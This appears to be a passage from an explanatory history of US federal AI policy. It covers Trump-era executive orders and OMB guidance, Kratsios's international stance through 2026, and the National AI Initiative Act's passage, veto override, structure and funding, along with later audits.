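A technical appendix covers a risk that Kratsios had not mentioned in 2018. Vought wrote that when people delegate decisions to AI, its pursuit of its defined goals "may diverge from the underlying or original human intent", a problem the federal research plan calls goal misspecification. For high-risk applications, he told agencies to consider back-up systems and ways of limiting what a system can do when it fails. The memo covered only "narrow" AI, meaning systems for specialized tasks, so it offered no direct guidance on general-purpose models, which later became the main subject of the debate about AI risk.

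### Principles for the government's own AI

Trump signed Executive Order 13960, on the use of AI by federal agencies, on December 3, 2020. The text in the Federal Register (2020) requires agencies to follow nine principles. Their AI must be:

1. lawful and respectful of American values, including privacy and civil rights;
2. purposeful, with benefits that significantly outweigh the risks;
3. accurate, reliable and effective for the uses for which its developers trained it;
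4. safe, secure and resilient against attack;
5. understandable to experts, users and others, as appropriate;
6. responsible and traceable, with clear human roles and good records;
7. regularly monitored, with ways to switch off a system that misbehaves;
8. transparent to Congress and the public, as far as practicable;
9. accountable, with audits, safeguards and staff training.

These demands are stricter than anything the administration proposed for companies. Agencies "shall adhere" to them, whereas M-21-06 asked regulators only to consider its principles. The order also required each agency to publish a yearly inventory of its AI uses, check its existing AI against the principles, and plan how to fix or retire any system that did not comply.

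The order had large exceptions for the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, national security systems, research, and AI inside common commercial products. Defense and intelligence officials had their own ethical principles, but the public would learn nothing about their uses of AI from the inventories. The order also gave no one a right to sue an agency that ignored it.

### Europe, China and international principles

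Kratsios opposed some international commitments but supported the AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies. The United States and 41 other countries adopted the principles in May 2019, and Kratsios spoke in support at the OECD's meeting in Paris. The principles call for AI that benefits people and the planet, respects human rights and fairness, and is transparent, robust and safe. They also call for developers and operators to be accountable for it. The principles are not binding, so the United States could endorse them without giving up any control over its own rules.

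The administration was more reluctant about the Global Partnership on AI, a forum for governments and experts that Canada and France had proposed. The United States was the only G7 country to hold back, because it was concerned that the partnership would hamper innovation. It joined in May 2020, shortly before the partnership began with 15 founding members. Kratsios argued that democracies needed shared principles to counter China's use of technology against civil liberties. He had made a similar case in Lisbon in November 2019, accusing the Chinese government of using technology for censorship and control and urging Europeans to side with the United States.

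When OMB released its draft guidance in January 2020, the White House urged European governments to avoid heavy-handed rules. The next month the European Commission proposed mandatory requirements for "high-risk" AI. Kratsios called the division between high-risk and other uses clumsy because risk lies on a spectrum. His criticism of the two-part test was reasonable, but M-21-06 also distinguished between higher and lower risks, and it described targeted checks on whether products met requirements as "essential" to a flexible approach. The main difference was that Europe wanted one law across many industries, while the White House left the decision to each agency.

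The argument about China does not settle that disagreement. China's surveillance of its citizens is a reason to limit what governments do with AI, and such limits are a form of regulation. The surveillance has little bearing on whether a company should have to test a medical or hiring program before selling it.

### Whether agencies carried out the orders

In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), Stanford researchers Lawrence, Cui and Ho checked how far the government had carried out Executive Orders 13859 and 13960 and the AI in Government Act of 2020, a law on federal agencies' expertise in and use of AI. They divided the orders and the Act into 45 requirements and searched public records in October and November 2022. Where a requirement was ambiguous, they gave agencies the benefit of the doubt.

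They could verify that the government had carried out fewer than 40 percent of the requirements. Their detailed results put the share lower, with about 27 percent implemented, 16 percent not implemented by the deadline, and 58 percent impossible to confirm either way. These results do not show that agencies ignored most of the requirements.

The results for the agency AI plans were worse. Of 41 agencies that probably had to publish a plan, 36 had not, including the departments of Transportation and Commerce. The five that had were Energy, Health and Human Services, Veterans Affairs, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Agency for International Development. Energy wrote "None" in every section. Health and Human Services identified 11 statutes that gave it powers over AI, 10 regulatory barriers and four planned regulatory actions. Its plan shows that an agency could do the exercise properly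 and that a search for barriers could lead to new rules.

Of the 220 agencies and sub-agencies that the order might cover, 76 percent had no inventory of AI use cases, but some of them may not have used AI. The fairest test is the group of 49 that an earlier survey had found using AI, and 47 percent of those had no inventory. Some published inventories were incomplete. Customs and Border Protection, for example, left out its facial recognition system for travelers, although it had a public website about the system.

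Lawrence and colleagues blamed a shortage of expertise and leadership, along with vague instructions. OMB had not listed which agencies needed a plan, and when the researchers asked a member of the Select Committee, they got no answer. The researchers acknowledged that they could see only public documents, that they gave trivial and important requirements equal weight, and that there were few comparable studies of other policies. Several agencies published inventories or explanations after the first results were released in December 2022. Because the study measured compliance with the paperwork, an agency that published no plan could still have regulated AI as lightly as Kratsios wanted.

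Most of the lapse occurred under President Biden. The agency plans were due on May 17, 2021, and the inventories in March 2022. The law firm Wiley had pointed out in *New Guidance on AI Regulations as Federal Agencies Plan Transition* that the memo pushed agencies' planning into the new administration. But Trump's OMB was also partly responsible because it issued the memo late. If it had met the August 2019 deadline, the same six-month allowance would have made the plans due in early 2020, nearly a year before Trump's term ended.

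### Kratsios's position in 2025 and 2026

Since returning to government, Kratsios has been blunter about international institutions. He addressed the United Nations Security Council on September 24, 2025, according to the Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*. Axios (2025) quoted him as saying that the United States "totally" rejected international bodies' efforts to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reported that no other country pushed back in this way. The UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance was a discussion forum with no power to control companies or governments, so he was objecting to what it might become. His position also doesn't address the risk from dangerous systems developed abroad, which national rules cannot prevent.

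*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), a speech given in New Delhi on February 20, 2026, is his fullest recent statement. He said that policy centered on "safety and speculative risks" protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He also warned that governments could use safety as a pretext for tyrannical control. The point about established companies has some merit, because large firms can afford compliance costs that small ones cannot, but it supports exempting small firms or simplifying the rules as much as it supports dropping them.

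In the same speech, he said a lack of public trust was one of two main obstacles to the use of AI in America. To earn that trust, he said, the country needed "regulatory and non-regulatory policy frameworks" that safeguard the public interest. He called for national legislation to protect children, workers and intellectual property, and for rules specific to each sector and use. He had already told G7 ministers in Montréal that the benefits of AI "will not be fully realized by complete de-regulation", as Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reported. This position is more balanced than "get out of the way" and is close to what OMB wrote in 2020.

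He has also continued to promote voluntary international principles. In September 2026 he and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick hosted a meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, where G20 ministers agreed on the "Carolina Principles". Countries that sign on would "reserve new regulation for novel considerations", as he put it in Geo News' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026), and otherwise rely on each sector's existing rules where appropriate. The ministers left formal adoption to the leaders' summit in December. American officials planned to press other countries not to create new bodies to oversee AI.

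The administration around him has changed more. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). Compliance is voluntary, so the order does not contradict Kratsios's opposition to heavy regulation. But it has the government look for dangers before anyone has been harmed, which fits poorly with his 2018 remark about imaginary beasts. According to *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026), by September the White House had completed a framework for these reviews but not published it, and officials were debating whether to create an AI regulator modeled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that polices American stockbrokers.

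It is unclear how much of this policy Kratsios controls. Curi described a struggle for influence between OSTP and the Commerce Department, which regulates chip exports and houses the government's center for AI standards. One of her sources called OSTP a group of "thinkers" without regulatory powers. The White House denied any rift. In October, Scripps News' *Jay Clayton set to be tapped as administration's new AI czar* (2026) reported that Trump was expected to have Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversee AI regulation policy.

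## Writing the program into law: the National AI Initiative Act and the veto

A later president could have quickly revoked Trump's AI orders, but Congress gave the research side of the program a firmer basis in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. It became law on January 1, 2021, as Division E of the annual defense authorization act. The Act organizes and authorizes government work on AI but places no duties on the companies that build or sell AI systems.

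### From committee bill to defense bill

Senators Martin Heinrich, Rob Portman and Brian Schatz introduced S. 1558, the earlier of two related bills, in May 2019. In March 2020 Eddie Bernice Johnson, the Democrat who chaired the House Science Committee, and Frank Lucas, its senior Republican, introduced H.R. 6216 with two more members from each party. The legal blog Inside Global Tech traces the final law to both bills, but the law follows the House bill more closely. It keeps that bill's definition of AI, its five-part structure and, according to the Computing Research Association's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act Inches Closer to Passage* (2020), its funding levels. The association, which represents academic and industrial computer scientists, claimed some credit for the Act, describing it as the result of two years' work on a research roadmap that computer scientists then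 helped turn into legislation.

Johnson and Lucas were blunter about the government's shortcomings than the White House had been. In the findings of the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020), they wrote that the government "lacks clear understanding" of what AI can do and whom it will affect, that researchers had too little access to good data and computing power, and that existing funding was "largely insufficient" for large interdisciplinary projects.

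By July 20, 2020, House leaders had added the AI bill to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for about six decades. This gave the AI bill a much better chance of becoming law than it would have had by itself. The addition looks hurried, because the text in the Congressional Record's *William M. (Mac) Thornberry National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2021* (2020) gives the number of divisions as four but lists five, with AI as the fifth. The House passed the defense bill the next day by 295 votes to 125. According to CSET's *Legislative Roundup* (2020), the Senate passed its own version two days later, 86 to 14. That version had no equivalent of the AI division, so negotiators from the two chambers had to decide whether to keep it, and they did.

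Congress made several changes between the committee's bill and the final law:

- The committee had listed the agencies that would sit on a coordinating body, including Labor and Transportation, which had no seat under the Select Committee's 2018 charter. The final law leaves membership to the OSTP director and the head of each agency.
- The committee had excluded the Pentagon from its definition of a participating agency. The final law includes it, and makes coordination among civilian, defense and intelligence research one of the Initiative's purposes.
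- A House provision would have made grant applicants write an ethics statement. The final law only asks the National Science Foundation and the Energy Department to report on options for requiring one.
- The committee had asked for a study of the country's computing needs. The final law creates a task force to plan a shared national resource, an idea that came from a separate pair of bills.

CRA also noticed that a reference to "voluntary standards" had disappeared. Congress had cut the phrase from the list of the Initiative's general activities but still told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to work on such standards.

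### What the White House said about the AI division

The White House tells Congress its position on a bill in a formal "statement of administration policy". Its official list, *Statements of Administration Policy*, has none on S. 1558 or H.R. 6216, but it has two on the defense bill, dated July 21 and December 8, 2020.

In the July statement, officials threatened a veto, mainly because the House wanted to rename military bases that honor Confederate leaders, SpaceNews reported. The officials also objected to dozens of other provisions, some as minor as a rule on food ingredients in military canteens. One objection was to an AI provision that would have made the head of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center report to the deputy secretary of defense. InsuranceNewsNet's copy of the statement, *OMB Issues Statement of Administration Policy on National Defense Authorization Act*, contains no objection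 to Division E, though the copy is missing some words.

The Office of Management and Budget (2020) sent negotiators a second long list of complaints on September 14. This list also doesn't mention the AI division, but that is poor evidence of approval because it concerned the Senate's bill, which had no such division. By December 8 the main dispute was over Section 230, the law that shields internet companies from lawsuits over what their users post. Inside Defense (2020) reported that Trump now intended to veto the bill because it did not repeal that law.

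The White House seems to have let the AI division pass without taking a public position. Officials raised complaints as minor as canteen food, so they would probably have mentioned a new office inside the White House if they had disliked it. But they did not endorse the division in either the July statement or the September letter, so the Act was more Congress's project than Kratsios's, though much of it followed his program.

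### The veto and the override

Trump vetoed the defense bill on December 23, 2020. In his veto message he called it a "gift" to China and Russia and gave these reasons:

- it did not repeal, or meaningfully change, Section 230;
- it required the renaming of some military bases;
- it limited the military construction money a president could use in a national emergency;
- it would slow the spread of 5G wireless networks, especially in rural areas;
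- it restricted his power to withdraw troops from Afghanistan, Germany and South Korea.

AI was not among them. Trump did not even repeat the July complaint about the Joint AI Center, although Congress had kept that provision.

A veto override needs two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber. The House voted 322 to 87 to override on December 28, and the Senate voted 81 to 13 on New Year's Day. These majorities reflect support for the defense bill, which authorized about $740 billion in spending, and it is impossible to tell from them how many members had read Division E or cared about it.

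### How the law defines AI, and when it expires

The *National AI Initiative Act* (2021), as reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, defines AI as a machine-based system that works toward objectives set by people and can produce predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect "real or virtual environments". Such a system uses input from machines and people to perceive its surroundings, automatically turns those perceptions into a model, and uses the model to work out options for information or action.

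The first half of the definition comes almost word for word from the OECD, whose AI principles Kratsios had supported in 2019. The definition is broad enough to include systems that don't learn from data, since the Act defines machine learning separately, as one application of AI. Trump adopted the definition by reference in his January 2025 order on AI.

The Initiative ends on January 1, 2031, ten years after enactment. Some of Division E may remain in force after that, because Congress placed NIST's new duties in the agency's governing statute, where they have no expiry date.

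### What the law created, and what it only made permanent

Much of the Act wrote existing practice into statute. The table separates this from what was new.

| Part of the Act | Before the Act | What Congress added |
|---|---|---|
| Interagency committee | The Select Committee, under a charter that expired in 2020 | A basis in statute, new co-chairs and a duty to propose a joint budget |
| Research plan | Editions in 2016 and 2019 | A new edition at least every three years, with ways to measure progress |
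| Research institutes | Seven, announced in August 2020 | Five-year awards that agencies can renew, and a network to link institutes |
| Count of AI spending | Yearly reports to OMB and OSTP under the 2019 order | A yearly report to 15 congressional committees |
| Initiative Office | OSTP staff did similar work informally | A permanent office with a director |
| Advisory committee | None | Outside experts, whom the commerce secretary appoints |
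| Research-resource task force | A request for advice on cloud computing | A full plan for shared computing and data |
| Risk framework | A federal plan for technical standards | Voluntary guidance on managing the risks of AI |

The Act gave the most useful new power to the interagency Select Committee, which could only recommend priorities under its 2018 charter. The Act requires the committee to propose a coordinated AI budget to OMB each year, so its members have to discuss how much each agency should spend. OMB can still reject the proposal. The OSTP director co-chairs the committee with an official from Commerce, Energy or the National Science Foundation, in annual rotation. DARPA, a co-chair in 2018, lost that role.

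The Initiative Office supports the committees, answers questions from agencies, companies and universities, and meets with outside groups, explicitly including civil rights and disability organizations. It has no authority over any agency's money.

The advisory committee partly addresses the complaints about closed meetings that followed the 2018 summit. Its members come from universities, companies, civil society and federal laboratories, and it must follow the open-meetings rules of the Federal Advisory Committee Act. Congress exempted it only from the rule that ends such committees after two years. Its subcommittee on law enforcement covers subjects that include bias in facial recognition.

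One of the advisory committee's 13 subjects is the state of AI science, including "progress toward artificial general intelligence", which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. OMB's regulatory guidance, issued six weeks earlier, had covered only narrow AI. Congress asked the committee to track progress toward general systems too, but it did not define artificial general intelligence, and the committee's findings would not oblige anyone to act.

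The task force's 12 members, four each from government, universities and private organizations, were to plan a National AI Research Resource, which would give academic researchers computing power and data that few universities can afford. The Act did not establish the resource or fund any computers.

The Act addressed safety mainly through research and voluntary standards. It required the research plan to cover safety, the Department of Energy to fund work on verifying and controlling AI systems, and NIST to develop a risk framework within two years. The framework had to define the qualities that make AI trustworthy, including safety, security, privacy, fairness and explainability, and offer methods for judging and reducing risks. It could not require anyone to use a particular product.

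### The authorized money

Congress authorized about $6.35 billion over five years, three-quarters of it for the National Science Foundation. The figures below are in millions of dollars.

| Agency | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| National Science Foundation | 868.0 | 911.4 | 957.0 | 1,004.8 | 1,055.1 | 4,796.3 |
| Energy Department | 200.0 | 214.0 | 229.0 | 245.0 | 262.2 | 1,150.1 |
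| NIST | 64.0 | 70.4 | 77.4 | 85.2 | 93.7 | 390.7 |
| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration | 10.0 | – | – | – | – | 10.0 |
| All four | 1,142.0 | 1,195.8 | 1,263.4 | 1,335.0 | 1,410.9 | 6,347.1 |

The annual increases are about 5 percent for the National Science Foundation, 7 percent for Energy and 10 percent for NIST. The ocean agency's $10 million was for a new AI center, and Congress authorized no sum after the first year. It also set no separate amount for the institutes, the Initiative Office or the advisory committee.

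Commentators often give the total as $6.5 billion, about $150 million too much. Rounding may explain part of the difference, since the three largest sums come to $6.4 billion if each is rounded up. Treating the money as already provided is a more serious mistake. Inside Global Tech, for example, wrote that Congress had "appropriated" $400 million to NIST, but the defense bill only authorizes the money, as Congress's official summary (2020) confirms.

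The Act came too late to affect fiscal 2021 funding, because Congress had settled that year's appropriations in December 2020. The National Science Foundation received $357.6 million for core AI, about 41 percent of the $868 million authorized. The actual shortfall was smaller, because the authorization also covered education and related research outside the core category. The White House had requested $831.2 million for all the foundation's AI research, only slightly less than Congress authorized.

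It is no easier to judge whether Congress funded the Act in full in later years. The official count of civilian AI research in fiscal 2023, $3.1 billion, is more than twice what the Act authorized for that year, but it includes agencies for which the Act authorized nothing, such as the National Institutes of Health.

### The launch of the Initiative Office

OSTP opened the Initiative Office on January 12, 2021, eight days before Trump left office. Its first director was Lynne Parker, who had worked on both research plans and was by then deputy U.S. chief technology officer. Kratsios predicted that the office would be "integral to the federal government's AI efforts for many years to come", FedScoop reported. Less than three weeks earlier, Trump had vetoed the bill that required the office, but in its announcement the White House presented the office as building on four years of the administration's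 own work, including a promise to double research spending, the first institutes and the guidance on regulation.

In January 2021 the National Science and Technology Council gave the Select Committee a new charter that made it the interagency committee the Act required. ACM SIGAI's *OSTP News* (2021) reported that the committee would also oversee the Initiative Office. Using the existing committee was sensible, since the law allowed OSTP to "establish or designate" one and a second body would have duplicated its work.

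### The Act in 2025 and 2026

The best overall account of what survives is *Artificial Intelligence*, a September 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. GAO found 94 current AI requirements that applied or had effects across the government. These came from five laws, six executive orders and three guidance documents, including the Initiative Act, both of Trump's first-term AI orders and OMB's 2020 memo on regulation.

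Eight of OSTP's nine requirements come from the Act, and Kratsios has been responsible for them as director since March 2025. He is now legally required to maintain a committee like the one he announced in 2018. The ninth, from the 2019 order, requires the Select Committee to advise the National Council for the American Worker. OSTP told the auditors that this council no longer exists.

The auditors listed duties but did not test how well anyone performed them. They describe the Initiative Office as having a director and staff on loan from other agencies but do not say how many, so its inclusion on the list does not show that it is active. OSTP and OMB officials declined to meet with the auditors, although OSTP commented in writing.

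The Commerce Department established the advisory committee in April 2022, three months after the committee's first report was due. Since January 2025 the committee has had a competitor in the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which can also advise the president on AI. Trump re-established the council, led by his own aides, with Kratsios, his science adviser, as a co-chair.

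Work on the research resource went further than the Act required. The task force finished in January 2023 and proposed a system that would cost $2.6 billion over six years. A year later the National Science Foundation opened a much smaller pilot, with computing time and other help from federal agencies and companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. In 2025 the foundation invited proposals for a center to run a longer-term version.

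NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, within weeks of the deadline. It divides risk management into four functions: *govern* (deciding who is responsible), *map* (working out where a system will operate and whom it could hurt), *measure* (testing for those harms), and *manage* (deciding what to do about them). A hospital buying software to rank emergency patients might put a senior doctor in charge, identify patients whose symptoms the software could misread, check its error rates for those patients, and then restrict its use or reject it. No federal regulator checks whether the hospital does any of this, and the framework sets no acceptable error rate.

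Congress supported this work again in the CHIPS Act of 2022, which directed NIST to keep developing standards and a framework for AI risks. The second Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan, which Kratsios co-signed, recommended removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework. NIST can revise the text, but the Initiative Act still requires the framework to define fairness and bias.

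The first edition of the research plan under the Act was due by January 1, 2023, but the Biden White House published it that May. It kept the eight strategies from the 2019 plan and added a ninth, on international cooperation. Under the Act's three-year limit, the next edition was due by May 2026. OSTP began early, asking in April 2025 for public comments on a plan that would focus on research that companies were unlikely to fund.

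In December 2022 Congress also wrote into law a part of the program that the Initiative Act had left out. The Advancing American AI Act requires OMB to make agencies keep inventories of their AI uses, which Trump's 2020 order had also required, for five years. In 2023 the auditors found about 1,200 current and planned uses, but the inventories still had incomplete and inaccurate entries. The auditors made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies on meeting the government's AI requirements, and by July 2025 agencies had carried out four.

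The Act authorized funding only through fiscal 2025, which ended on September 30, 2025. The programs can continue because Congress can still appropriate money for them, but they no longer have an agreed target for future budgets. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of a broader law, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Axios, it would establish the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, in statute and give it $100 million a year. It would also block state laws on the development of AI models for three years, which goes well beyond the 2020 Act. Axios expected the draft to have difficulty passing both chambers and noted that the White House was skeptical of strict requirements on companies.
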